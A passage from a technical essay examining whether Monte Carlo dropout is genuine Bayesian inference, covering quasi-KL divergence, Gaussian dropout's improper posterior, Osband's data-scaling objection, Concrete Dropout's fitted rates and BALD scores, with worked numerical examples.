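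A normal prior fails this test against dropout's $q$. The prior gives every single value of $w$ a probability of zero, but $q$ gives $w=0$ a probability of 0.2. At $w=1$, the formula would divide $q$'s probability of 0.8 by the prior's density of 0.24 per unit of weight. These are different kinds of quantity, so their ratio is not meaningful. The posterior has the same problem, because multiplying a normal density by an ordinary likelihood gives another density.

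Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, identified this mismatch and concluded that standard variational inference is impossible with dropout's $q$ and a normal prior. They call the divergence undefined, whereas other writers set it to infinity. The choice hardly matters for training, because a divergence that is undefined or infinite for every setting of the learned weights has no useful minimum.

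The mismatch can also occur on a line, not just at isolated points. Hron and colleagues compare a normal distribution that puts all its probability on a line in the plane with an ordinary two-dimensional normal distribution, which gives that line probability zero.

### Two repairs with one limit

One repair is to add narrow normal noise to each point, as Gal and Ghahramani did in their derivation. They suggested setting the noise's standard deviation $s$ to the smallest step a computer can represent, for example $10^{-33}$. The logarithm of $s$ is then a constant, about −76, and the divergence is finite. The noise is so small that the computer in effect rounds it away, so the sampled weights look exactly like those of ordinary dropout.

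Gal later proposed a different fix, which also changes the prior. It replaces the continuous prior with a fine grid of values, each with a small positive probability, and moves the points of $q$ onto the same grid, so the divergence becomes an ordinary sum. *Concrete Dropout* uses this version.

Both repairs raise the same worry. The value of the divergence depends on an arbitrary choice, the width of the noise or the spacing of the grid, and grows without limit as either one shrinks. In the one-weight example with $l=1$, it comes out as follows for two possible learned values:

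| Repair | KL to prior, $m=1$ | KL to prior, $m=2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, $s=0.1$ | 1.71 | 2.91 | 1.20 |
| Normal noise, $s=10^{-6}$ | 13.22 | 14.42 | 1.20 |
| Grid, spacing $10^{-3}$ | 7.73 | 8.93 | 1.20 |
| Grid, spacing $10^{-6}$ | 14.63 | 15.83 | 1.20 |
| Limit, with the growing part removed | 0.82 | 2.02 | 1.20 |

The part that grows is the same for both learned values, so it cancels when they are compared. Theorem 4 of Hron and colleagues proves this in general. It assumes a prior with a continuous density and a $q$ that lies on a finite or countable set of points with rational coordinates, plus some technical conditions. As the noise shrinks or the grid becomes finer, one can subtract a sequence of constants that does not depend on $q$ or the prior, and both repairs then converge to the same limit:

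$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\Big].$$

They call it the quasi-KL divergence. It looks like the ordinary formula, but $q(w)$ is now the probability of a point and $p(w)$ is the prior's density there. For a layer with $K$ droppable units, $n$ weights and a normal prior of length-scale $l$, it works out to

$$\mathrm{QKL}=\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K H_p+\frac n2\log\frac{2\pi}{l^2},\qquad H_p=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

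provided that different masks give different weights. In the one-weight example this is $0.40-0.50+0.92=0.82$.

The theorem also drops two assumptions from Gal and Ghahramani's earlier argument, which justified their approximation for columns with many normally distributed entries. Hron and colleagues object to such assumptions because training determines the entries, and because common initialisation schemes keep a column's length roughly constant however many entries it has. The limit holds without either assumption because the noise around any two distinct points stops overlapping once it is narrow enough.

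### What survives and what does not

The training procedure doesn't change, because only the first term of the quasi-KL depends on the learned weights $M$, and that term is the weight decay in the dropout loss. The gradients are therefore the ones Gal and Ghahramani already used, and premise 3 holds if "divergence" means the quasi-KL. Hron and colleagues point out that dropout already follows the gradients of the limit, so it doesn't matter here that the minimum of a limit can differ from the limit of the minima.

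With an ordinary KL divergence, the variational objective (expected log-likelihood minus KL to the prior) can never exceed the log evidence, $\log p(D)$. With the quasi-KL, this bound no longer holds. The objective's upper limit is instead the logarithm of the sum of $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ over the points of $q$, whereas the evidence is the integral of $p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$ over all $w$. In the one-weight example at $m=1$, this limit is −3.33, slightly above the log evidence of −3.36.

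A gap of 0.03 looks harmless, but it can become enormous when someone uses the objective to choose the prior. In many Bayesian methods one picks the prior's parameters by maximising the lower bound, because the evidence tends to be low for priors that suit the data badly. Here is what happens in the example if we keep $p=0.8$, vary the length-scale $l$ and refit the learned weight each time:

| $l$ | Prior standard deviation | Learned weight | Log evidence | Objective with quasi-KL |
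|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | −3.36 | −3.48 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.057 | −5.32 | −3.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | −5.46 | −1.27 |

The log evidence is highest at about $l=0.90$. The objective has a small local peak at $l=1.2$, but beyond $l\approx4.2$ it rises indefinitely. As $l$ grows, the prior concentrates around zero, the learned weight shrinks towards zero, and both points of $q$ end up where the prior density is very high. Maximizing the objective over $l$ therefore leads to a prior under which the output doesn't depend on the input.

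Hron and colleagues warn that tuning the prior this way can favour regions where the variational family happens to do well. They suggest this might explain why users of MC dropout usually have to set the prior by a grid search on validation error. If so, the search replaces the marginal likelihood used in a standard Bayesian analysis, and it selects the prior that predicts best in combination with dropout. That prior can be a sensible choice, but its selection is not evidence that it is the right one.

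Unlike a divergence, the quasi-KL can also be negative, and it changes with the units of measurement. Expressing the single weight in units a tenth as large would divide the prior's density by ten and raise the quasi-KL from 0.82 to 3.12, although the two distributions would be unchanged.

Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising it gives a good approximation. They work out one encouraging case, in which a normal distribution with fewer dimensions approximates a full one. The optimum keeps the directions of largest variance and gets the variance along them right, which is the same solution as principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data in a few dimensions. Suppose the target varies along two perpendicular directions with variances 4 and 1, and the approximation has to lie on a line. The best approximation lies along the first direction with variance 4, and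 has zero variance along the second, as if the position there were known exactly. This result concerns normal distributions on lines and planes, so it doesn't tell us much about dropout's rectangular arrangement of points.

### Gaussian dropout and the choice of prior

Replacing the zeros and ones with continuous noise leads to a different problem, an improper posterior. Gaussian dropout multiplies each unit or weight by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. In 2015 Kingma, Salimans and Welling interpreted it as variational inference with a prior under which the KL term does not depend on the learned weights, so that the noise is the only regulariser. The only prior with this property is the log-uniform $p(w)=C/|w|$, which is improper because its total probability is infinite. In *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) proved that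 the posterior is generally improper too. If the likelihood is continuous and positive at $w=0$, the posterior has infinite mass around that point, so there is no proper posterior to approximate. Cutting the prior off at a smallest and a largest weight size doesn't help. For a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, Hron and colleagues showed that the posterior mean can go to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the limits widen. By their formula, it is about 15 if the weight's size can lie between $e^{-5}$ and $e^5$, and about 1,100 for limits of $e^{-10}$ and $e^{10}$.

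With separate noise for each weight, this $q$ has a density. But if all the weights leaving a unit share one noise variable, as they do in ordinary dropout, $q$ is again confined to a line and the divergence is infinite or undefined. Hron and colleagues conclude that Gaussian dropout is better understood as maximum likelihood with a penalty on weights that are large relative to their noise. Gaussian dropout may still predict well for that reason, but its uncertainty estimates lose their usual Bayesian meaning. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) likewise treats the choice of prior as what keeps Gaussian dropout from being Bayesian inference.

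Another option is a prior with the same random zeros as $q$. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) used one to bound a randomised predictor's error on new data. The predictor draws a mask and adds standard normal noise to each weight that the mask keeps. The prior does the same with all learned weights set to zero. The divergence between the two is finite because dropped weights are zero under both and contribute nothing. Each kept weight contributes half the square of its learned value, so the total is $\tfrac p2\lVert M\rVert^2$ on average, which is weight decay with $l=1$. This is a genuine KL divergence, but for a noisier distribution than the one MC dropout samples from. *MAGDrop* (2025) also uses a prior with the same support as its approximate posterior to obtain an exact formula for the KL.

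*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) places the mask in the prior as well. It shows that dropout noise corresponds to a spike-and-slab prior, which mixes a point mass at zero with a broad distribution over other values. The point mass matches the one in $q$ at zero, but the prior still has only a density at the learned value $m$, so the divergence remains undefined without added noise.

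Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly interpret MC dropout as changing the Bayesian model by attaching a random on-off variable to each weight. It then fits single values to the weights and draws the on-off variables from their prior, without updating them on the data. A full Bayesian treatment of that model would let the data change the probability that a given unit is on, whereas MC dropout keeps it at $p$ however much the predictions depend on that unit.

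### A regression with ten weights

Le Folgoc and colleagues tested several approximations on a problem with a known posterior. The model is a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps (radial basis functions). They drew the ten true weights from a standard normal distribution, generated data with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and gave every method the noise level. The output is linear in the weights, so the exact posterior is normal and has a closed form. Applying dropout to each weight separately gives $2^{10}=1024$ masks and as many point masses.

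| Approximation | Log density at the true weights | KL from exact posterior to approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting weights | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| MC dropout | $-\infty$ | $\infty$ |
| Independent normals | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Normal with low-rank correlations, rank 1 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| The same, rank 2 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| The same, rank 4 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| The same, rank 10 | 15.1 | 0.8 |

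None of the 1,024 points matched the true weights, so MC dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues count this as a failed sanity check and consider the method essentially non-Bayesian.

I think the infinite entries in both columns prove less than that. A normal distribution also gives the exact true weights a probability of zero, but it has a positive density there, and a set of points has no density to compare with it. The KL column measures the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation, the opposite direction to the one that variational inference minimises. This divergence is infinite for any finite set of points, because the exact posterior gives probability to regions that contain none of them. A million perfect draws from the exact posterior would also get $-\infty$ and $\infty$, even though they approximate it well. Dropout would therefore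 get the same two values whatever data it was trained on.

A fairer comparison needs a measure that works for point masses. One is the Wasserstein distance, which (in one common version) is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Hron and colleagues mention it as an alternative to the quasi-KL that takes more computation. In the one-weight regression, the distance to the exact posterior is 0.41 for a single point at the best-fitting weight and 0.37 for dropout with $p=0.8$. It would be 0.25 for two equally likely points at 0.67 and 1.33. Dropout is slightly closer to the posterior here than an ordinary trained network, but further away than two well-placed points, because one of its points has to be at zero.

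This supports the stronger part of Le Folgoc and colleagues' argument, which concerns where the points lie. Their plot of all 1,024 fitted curves shows that the locations come from switching bumps off and have little to do with how well the data determine each weight. Ten bumps are an extreme case, however. A wide layer adds up many small contributions, so dropping a few units may change the output only slightly, and the predictions can be spread smoothly even though the weights take only discrete values.

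The finite entries also need care, because the rank-4 version has a higher divergence than independent normals even though each larger family of normals contains the smaller ones. This could be because the methods minimised the divergence in the opposite direction from the one in the table, or because simple low-rank families had trouble converging, as Le Folgoc and colleagues report. They describe all the normal approximations as performing similarly.

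### Implicit distributions

A distribution is implicit if one can draw samples from it but its density does not exist or is too hard to compute. The samples usually come from a program that draws simple random noise $z$ and passes it through a function, $w=f(z)$. If $f$ is simple and invertible, the density is easy to find. For example, if $z$ is standard normal, $w=\mu+\sigma z$ has the normal density with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $f$ is a neural network that sends many values of $z$ to the same $w$, finding the density at $w$ requires summing the contributions of all those values. And if $z$ has fewer dimensions than $w$, the samples lie on a lower-dimensional surface and the distribution has no density.

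Le Folgoc and colleagues describe implicit distributions as unusually expressive but hard to train, because the evidence lower bound contains the entropy of $q$ and therefore the logarithm of its density. Dropout is a simple implicit distribution that samples a random mask and multiplies it by the learned weights. It has no density over the weights, so more computation would not provide one. But unlike with most implicit distributions, the exact probability of each value dropout can produce, $p^k(1-p)^{K-k}$, is easy to compute.

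In regression, the predictive distribution for one input still has a density, a mixture of normals, even though the distribution over the weights does not. In classification, the average prediction is an ordinary list of probabilities.

Other approximate posteriors divide along the same line:

| Approximate posterior | Where its probability lies | Density over the weights |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | one point per mask, all set by one learned weight vector | no |
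| Deep ensemble | one point per network, each set by its own training run | no |
| Stored MCMC samples | one point per sample | no, though the target posterior has one |
| Independent normals | everywhere | yes |
| Laplace approximation | everywhere, if the curvature is positive in all directions | yes |
| Gaussian dropout, separate noise per weight | everywhere, unless a learned weight is zero | yes |
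| Gaussian dropout, shared noise per unit | on a line for each unit | no |

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. It usually has far fewer points than dropout, often five or ten, but they can lie anywhere in the space of weights. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the weights of one trained network, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where the loss is flat.

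A density makes it possible to calculate some quantities, such as the KL divergence to the prior, but it doesn't make an approximation accurate. An approximation built from independent normals has a density but misses every correlation between weights, which tends to make it too narrow. Ensembles have no density, and how well they work in practice has to be tested empirically.

### The entropy of the masks

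Although $q$ has no density, it does have an entropy in the discrete sense, the average of $-\log$ of the probability of each point. Suppose every droppable unit has at least one non-zero outgoing weight. Different masks then give different weights, so the entropy of the weights equals the entropy of the mask. Writing $z_i$ for the mask entry of unit $i$, which is 1 with probability $p$,

$$H(q)=-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^K\big(z_i\log p+(1-z_i)\log(1-p)\big)\Big]=K H_p.$$

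This is $K$ times the entropy of a single on-off draw. For 1,024 units it comes to 710 at $p=0.5$ and 512 at $p=0.8$. (If layers have different keep probabilities, one adds up their separate totals.)

The entropy of $q$ does not depend on the learned weights, so it is the same at random initialization, after training on ten examples and after training on ten million. In the one-weight regression, by contrast, the differential entropy of the exact distribution over the weight falls from 1.42 before any data to 0.52 after the two observations, and to −1.69 if each measurement is made a hundred times. With $p=0.8$, refitting dropout to the larger dataset moves the learned weight from 1.00 to 1.20, but the entropy of $q$ stays at 0.50.

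The entropy of $q$ cannot measure how much a network has learned. BALD scores an input by the expected drop in the entropy of the weights. Refitting dropout at a fixed $p$ and comparing the entropies before and after would give a score of zero for every input, however informative. A useful score has to be computed from the predictions. An ensemble has the same limitation, since five equally probable networks with different weights have an entropy of $\log 5=1.61$ whatever they were trained on.

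Adding a fixed amount of noise to the points does not help either, because it only adds a constant that depends on the width of the noise, and the total entropy goes to minus infinity as the noise shrinks. For a given width, the entropy changes only if the keep probability $p$ changes or if a unit's outgoing weights all become exactly zero, so that two masks give the same network. *Concrete Dropout* learns $p$, so its objective must include the term $-K H_p$, which pushes $p$ towards 0.5. Ordinary dropout can omit the term because it is constant when $p$ is fixed.

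## What the dropout rate controls, and whether uncertainty shrinks with data

At a fixed dropout rate, the entropy of the masks stays the same however much data the network was trained on. The spread of its predictions could still shrink with more data, because it also depends on the learned weights. The spread must shrink to count as epistemic uncertainty, but a model with a single weight shows that it may not.

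### One weight, any amount of data

Suppose the data follow $y=wx$ plus noise, with a true weight of 2. A forward pass uses $w=mz$, where $m$ is the learned weight and $z$ is the mask entry. Without weight decay, the expected squared error on one observation is

$$p\,(y-mx)^2+(1-p)\,y^2.$$

The second term does not contain $m$, so training minimises the ordinary squared error, and the learned weight is the least-squares estimate for every value of $p$. If the noise averages out, $m=2$ for any number of observations $N$. At $x=1$, each pass returns 2 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the variance across passes is $p(1-p)m^2$. For $p=0.9$, this is $0.09\times4=0.36$, a standard deviation of 0.6, whether there are ten observations or ten thousand.

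The exact posterior, by contrast, narrows as data accumulate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, all inputs are at 1 and the prior is weak, the posterior standard deviation of $w$ is about $0.5/\sqrt N$. This is 0.16 at ten observations, 0.05 at a hundred and 0.005 at ten thousand, so the dropout spread is 4, 12 and 120 times too wide, respectively.

The spread also depends on something that should not affect it. Doubling the true weight doubles the spread but leaves the exact posterior just as wide as before. Halving the noise has the opposite pattern, since it halves the width of the posterior and leaves the spread alone. The average of the passes is off too, at 1.8 instead of 2, and more data won't correct it. (Some software divides the kept outputs by $p$. Training then gives $m=1.8$, and the passes still return 2 or 0.)

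Weight decay pulls $m$ towards zero, but this pull weakens as $N$ increases, so the dropout spread grows with the data. In the two-observation regression from the earlier sections, dropout with $p=0.8$ has a spread of 0.40 at $x=1$, which happens to be close to the exact 0.41. If the experimenter makes each measurement a hundred times, the exact value falls to 0.04 and the dropout spread rises to 0.48.

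### Osband's objection

Ian Osband raised this problem in 2016 in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, which uses "risk" for aleatoric uncertainty and "uncertainty" only for the epistemic kind. Osband argued that a fixed dropout rate produces a spread that does not go away as the parameters become known, so the spread cannot measure epistemic uncertainty.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a similar point as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their training loss is the average loss over the data plus a penalty of fixed strength. Copying every example a thousand times does not change the average, so the optimal weights and the spread stay the same. An agent that relies on dropout therefore has the same uncertainty whether it has seen a set of observations once or a thousand times.

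They admit that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", and a defender of MC dropout could reject its assumption about the penalty. Gal and Ghahramani's formula makes the weight decay proportional to $1/N$, so a thousand copies of the data would change the learned weights. But this doesn't solve the problem, because the dropout rate stays fixed. In the regression above, the weaker weight decay made the spread grow.

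Gal later accepted much of the criticism. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall thank Osband for discussions that led to their work. They describe a "degeneracy" when the dropout rate is fixed, where a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by making its weights smaller. To eliminate that uncertainty, it would need weights of zero, and then it couldn't fit the data.

### Many units can share the work

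One reply is that real networks have thousands of units, and the loss of any one of them may hardly matter. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, solves dropout training exactly for linear regression with any number of inputs, so it is possible to check how far this goes. Replace the single input with $K$ identical copies, each with its own weight and its own mask entry, and keep the prior weak. Every learned weight is then $2/(pK+1-p)$, and the standard deviation across passes at $x=1$ is

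$$\frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)K}}{pK+1-p}\approx 2\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pK}}.$$

With $p=0.9$, this is 0.21 for ten units, 0.067 for a hundred and 0.021 for a thousand. The spread shrinks because the expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance across masks, so training penalises the spread at the training inputs. Training can reduce it by dividing the prediction into many small contributions, so that the effects of randomly dropping them average out.

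So redundancy reduces the spread, but the formula contains the number of units, not the number of observations. Matching the exact posterior would take about 18 units for ten observations, 180 for a hundred and 18,000 for ten thousand. Users normally fix a network's width before training, so a network with the right spread for one size of dataset will be too confident with less data and not confident enough with more.

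A nonlinear network has more freedom than this linear example. Training can reduce the spread at the training inputs and leave it large elsewhere, so the spread may still rise away from the data even if its overall size is arbitrary. Training may also compensate for the dropout rate, which would explain why Gal and Ghahramani's tanh networks looked about equally uncertain at rates of 0.1 and 0.2. The linear example with a hundred units predicts a spread 1.5 times as large at 0.2, and according to the thesis chapter, a lower dropout rate generally means lower predictive uncertainty for a network of a given size.

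### Fitting the rate to the data

The other reply is to stop treating the rate as fixed. Gal, Hron and Kendall add the keep probability of each layer to the quantities that training adjusts. The variational objective, divided by $N$, already contains what they need. For a layer with $K$ droppable units, the KL term is

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2N}\lVert M\rVert^2-\frac{K}{N}H_p$$

plus a constant, once one of the earlier repairs has made it finite. Dropping units makes the predictions worse, so the likelihood favours a low dropout rate, while the mask entropy $H_p$ pulls the rate towards 0.5. The strength of that pull is proportional to $K/N$. For a layer of 1,024 units this ratio is about 100 at ten observations and 0.1 at ten thousand, so the likelihood gradually takes over as the data accumulate.

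Gradient descent cannot adjust $p$ through an ordinary mask. A computer draws a mask entry by comparing a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 with the dropout rate, and a tiny change in the rate almost never changes the outcome. Gal, Hron and Kendall first tried an estimator that works with zeros and ones, but its gradients were too noisy. They then replaced each mask entry with a continuous one,

$$\tilde z = 1-\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\Big[\log\frac{1-p}{p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right),$$

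where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $t$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. This is the Concrete distribution, after which they named the method. At $p=0.8$, a draw of $u=0.5$ gives $\tilde z\approx1$ and a draw of $u=0.85$ gives 0.03. Only about 7% of draws give a value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the relaxed mask is nearly binary but changes smoothly with $p$. The KL term still treats the mask as binary, an approximation that they expect to hold only at low temperatures.

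The thesis chapter proves that, for linear regression, fitting the dropout rate answers Osband's objection in the limit. As $N$ goes to infinity, the best rate goes to zero, and the approximate posterior contracts to a single point, as the exact one does. But Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee on how fast it converges or on its error relative to exact Bayesian inference.

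The example with true weight 2 and noise of 0.5 makes their point concrete. With one unit and a weak prior, the optimal dropout rate is $1/(1+e^{8N})$. After a single observation this is already 0.0003, which gives a spread of 0.04 when the exact posterior has 0.5. For a hundred identical units that share one fitted rate, the standard deviations at $x=1$ work out as follows:

| Observations | Exact posterior | One unit, rate 0.1 | 100 units, rate 0.1 | 100 units, fitted rate | Value of the fitted rate |
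|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.0050 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.0037 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.60 | 0.067 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Fitting the dropout rate makes the spread shrink with more data, as it should, whereas the fixed-rate spread does not. But the fitted spread barely changes until $N$ nears the square of the number of units, then falls exponentially, while the exact standard deviation falls steadily as $1/\sqrt N$. The fitted spread is more than six times too wide at a thousand observations and effectively zero at a hundred thousand. The uncertainty left at a given $N$ still depends on the width of the layer.

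### What the fitted rates did in practice

Gal, Hron and Kendall tested their method on data from the line $y=2x+8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the number of points grew from ten to 10,000, the fitted rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimated noise approached its true value, and the epistemic uncertainty declined.

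However, the decline was small. The thesis chapter describes the same experiment, with fitted dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.2 at 10,000 points, and its plots show the epistemic standard deviation falling from about 1.1 to about 0.6. By comparison, the standard error of an ordinary straight-line fit to such data averages about 0.45 at ten points and 0.014 at 10,000. A flexible network should have more uncertainty than a straight line because it can fit more shapes, but it is still hard to justify losing only about half of the uncertainty when the dataset becomes a thousand times larger. Based on the hundred-unit example, one would expect this slow decline in wide layers.

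On the MNIST digits, the fitted dropout rates in the first two layers fell to zero as the training set grew, while the rates in later layers changed relatively little. With the dataset held fixed, wider networks had higher rates in every layer but the first. Gal, Hron and Kendall interpret this as a sign that larger models have more epistemic uncertainty. That may be right, but the $K/N$ factor in the objective would also raise the rates if the extra units were redundant and added no uncertainty about the function.

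They also fitted dropout rates while an agent learned to balance a pendulum on a cart. The rates and the uncertainty of the agent's model both fell over the episodes without a preset schedule. The total reward only matched that of an earlier agent with a constant rate of 0.1, so the experiment shows that the estimates adapted, but not that this improved the agent's performance.

The regression benchmarks show how much the results depend on the other settings. These are average test log-likelihoods on three of the nine datasets, where higher is better:

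| Dataset | Rate tuned by hand | Fitted rate | Fitted rate, noise level refitted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.34 | −2.72 | −2.35 |
| Concrete Strength | −2.82 | −3.51 | −3.12 |
| Yacht Hydrodynamics | −1.37 | −1.75 | −0.77 |

Fitting the rate alone made all three scores worse. Refitting the noise precision $\tau$ afterwards made up for this on Boston Housing and more than made up for it on Yacht Hydrodynamics. Over all nine datasets, the final version had a slightly better average rank than hand-tuned dropout (2.44 against 2.56), but the difference was well within the stated error. The main benefit was avoiding the search over rates. On a road-scene segmentation task, where such a search can take weeks, fitted rates raised the accuracy score from 67.2 to 67.4 and also improved calibration.

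### When the rate stands in for noise

An experiment in *Deep Insights* suggests why the noise level matters so much. Gal and van der Wilk fixed the noise precision in advance, trained networks with four hidden layers at several dropout rates, and checked whether the rate with the best variational objective also had the best test log-likelihood. It did at $\tau=50$, where the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.14. Networks without dropout could not account for the full scatter of the data, and raising the rate covered more of it, up to a point. At $\tau=10$, where the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, the network fitted well without dropout. But the objective was best at a rate of 0.5, which gave a worse test log-likelihood than no dropout.

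So in the first case, dropout improved both the objective and the test score by making up for noise that the model did not account for. The resulting spread would look like epistemic uncertainty, although much of it represented aleatoric uncertainty. For the second case, one of several possible explanations in the chapter is that the entropy term may have outweighed the likelihood. The two measures did agree when the $\tau=10$ experiment was repeated with a thousand times as many data points. The chapter also suggests, more awkwardly for the theory, that the dropout rate may be part of the model, like the prior, rather than a parameter of the approximation. Changing the rate would then change the posterior itself, and a higher objective would no longer mean a closer approximation.

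### What adaptive rates leave to the user

Fitting the dropout rate to data still leaves the user other settings to choose. Gal, Hron and Kendall chose a prior length-scale by hand for each regression dataset, using validation performance. The length-scale also affects the spread, since a shorter one allows more erratic functions and therefore more uncertainty. The researchers also had to start the noise precision at a low value to avoid bad local optima during training. In the segmentation experiment, the strength of the entropy term included a factor of 0.01 that they did not derive. However, starting the dropout rate anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5 led to similar results.

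Other methods let the dropout rate vary between inputs or between parts of the model. In 2013, Ba and Frey proposed computing the rate from the input with a second network laid over the first, but Gal, Hron and Kendall considered this impractical for large models because it makes them even larger. The thesis chapter derives a version from a spike-and-slab prior in which the chance of dropping a group of weights depends on their learned magnitude. The formula contains an exponential that makes it numerically unstable, so the chapter leaves this version for future work.

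In computer graphics, for example, *UGOD* (2026) applies dropout to 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs. Part of the model learns an uncertainty for each blob, and this uncertainty determines the blob's drop probability. This reverses the order in MC dropout, where the uncertainty results from the drop probability. *UGOD* also blocks gradients from the dropout step to the uncertainty, because otherwise training could inflate a blob's uncertainty as a way of dropping it more often.

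This gives each blob its own dropout rate, but only within limits that the user sets. The rate can't exceed a cap multiplied by a schedule that changes over training, and the relaxed mask has a temperature, as in Concrete Dropout. More importantly, the uncertainty estimates no longer come from the dropout step. Their quality depends on the part of the model that learned them, so this kind of adaptive dropout does not show that the spread across masks measures ignorance.

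### Which layers, and at what rate

The placement of dropout can matter as much as its rate. Suppose one input feeds a hundred linear hidden units, whose weighted outputs add up to the prediction, and the true slope is again 2. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 on the input gives a spread of 0.6 at $x=1$, because losing the input removes the whole signal. The same rate on the hidden units gives 0.067. The data are the same and the average predictions are close, but the estimated uncertainty is nine times as large with dropout on the input.

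Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, applied dropout only to the hidden layers because dropping one of just a few input features can disrupt the whole input, and dropout in the output layer makes the uncertainty harder to interpret. They also cite Verdoja and Kyrki's *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) as evidence that the method can behave unexpectedly and is very sensitive to the choice of dropout parameter.

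The fitted dropout rate for the input layer fell to essentially zero on all the regression datasets. Gal, Hron and Kendall see this as support for the variational explanation, because it matches the common practice of using little dropout in the early layers. The one-unit calculation above suggests a simpler reason. When no other unit carries the same information, the likelihood penalises every drop heavily, and the fitted rate falls to near zero after very few observations. A rate near zero could then mean that the inputs are not redundant, even if the data leave the first layer's weights quite uncertain. MC dropout would treat those weights as known whether or not the data had determined them.

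Studies agree less about the deeper layers. An earlier grid search on Bayesian SegNet, a segmentation network, found that dropout worked best in the middle layers, which had the most parameters. In the segmentation network of Gal, Hron and Kendall, the fitted rates were highest in the second and last layers and close to zero in the first and middle ones. The networks had different architectures, so both results could be right, but they offer little guidance on where to place dropout in another network.

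Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates as low as 0.005 in their regression tests, while most vision models at the time of *Concrete Dropout* left the rate at 0.5. In the example with many identical units, raising the rate from 0.005 to 0.5 makes the spread about 14 times as large. A search over validation data can narrow the choice, but ten candidate rates in each of four layers make 10,000 combinations. The search also selects for good total predictive variance, which can be right even when the epistemic part is wrong. A more direct check is to train the network on a tenth of the data, then on all of it, and see whether the spread falls in the regions where the new data lie. If it doesn't, the spread reflects the chosen rate and the width of the layers more than what the network has yet to learn.

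## Entropy and mutual information for a single prediction

To act on the spread of predictions across dropout passes, for example to rank inputs by how useful their labels would be, a user has to turn it into a score, usually entropy or mutual information. Both scores require output probabilities, some of which MC dropout gives exactly and others of which it can only estimate from samples.

For a single mask, everything is explicit. A classifier's softmax gives a probability for each class, and a regression network with noise precision $\tau$ gives a normal density around its output. The predictive distribution averages these over all masks $z$:

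$$q(y\mid x)=\sum_z q(z)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

The prediction for each dropout mask is easy to compute, but a network with 1,024 droppable units has about $10^{308}$ masks. The predictive distribution averages over all of them, so it can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from $T$ sampled masks. This hardly matters for the class probabilities, because their average over $T$ passes is unbiased and has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt T$, or 0.05 for a hundred passes. Entropy is harder to estimate because it involves the logarithm of the average.

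### Information about the weights, computed at the output

Taken literally, the BALD score is the expected drop in the entropy of the weights after learning the label:

$$I = H[w\mid D]-\mathbb E_{y}\,H[w\mid D,(x,y)].$$

This form looks impractical for a neural network because it requires the entropy of the posterior and a new posterior for every possible label. But mutual information is symmetric, so the information the label provides about the weights equals the information the weights provide about the label. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) use this symmetry in *Looking at the posterior* to derive the familiar form, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. That form uses only output probabilities, so it doesn't matter that dropout's $q$ has no density.

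An example with two masks shows that both ways of computing the mutual information give the same value. Suppose the masks are equally likely, and one gives class A a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Before the label is known, the entropy of the mask is $\log 2=0.693$. If the label is A, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the masks to 0.9 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.325. If the label is B, the probabilities are swapped and the entropy is the same, so the expected drop is 0.368. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 and each mask's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the difference is also 0.368.

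With MC dropout, the BALD score assumes a learner who starts from dropout's $q$ and then makes some masks more probable than others. Retraining a dropout network instead changes the learned weights and leaves the mask probabilities fixed. The score therefore predicts the effect of an update that the user never carries out.

Linander and colleagues point out that the score has the advantage of excluding uncertainty about irrelevant weights. Even large uncertainty about a weight adds nothing to the score for $x$ if that weight has no influence on the label of $x$.

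### Estimating the score from T passes

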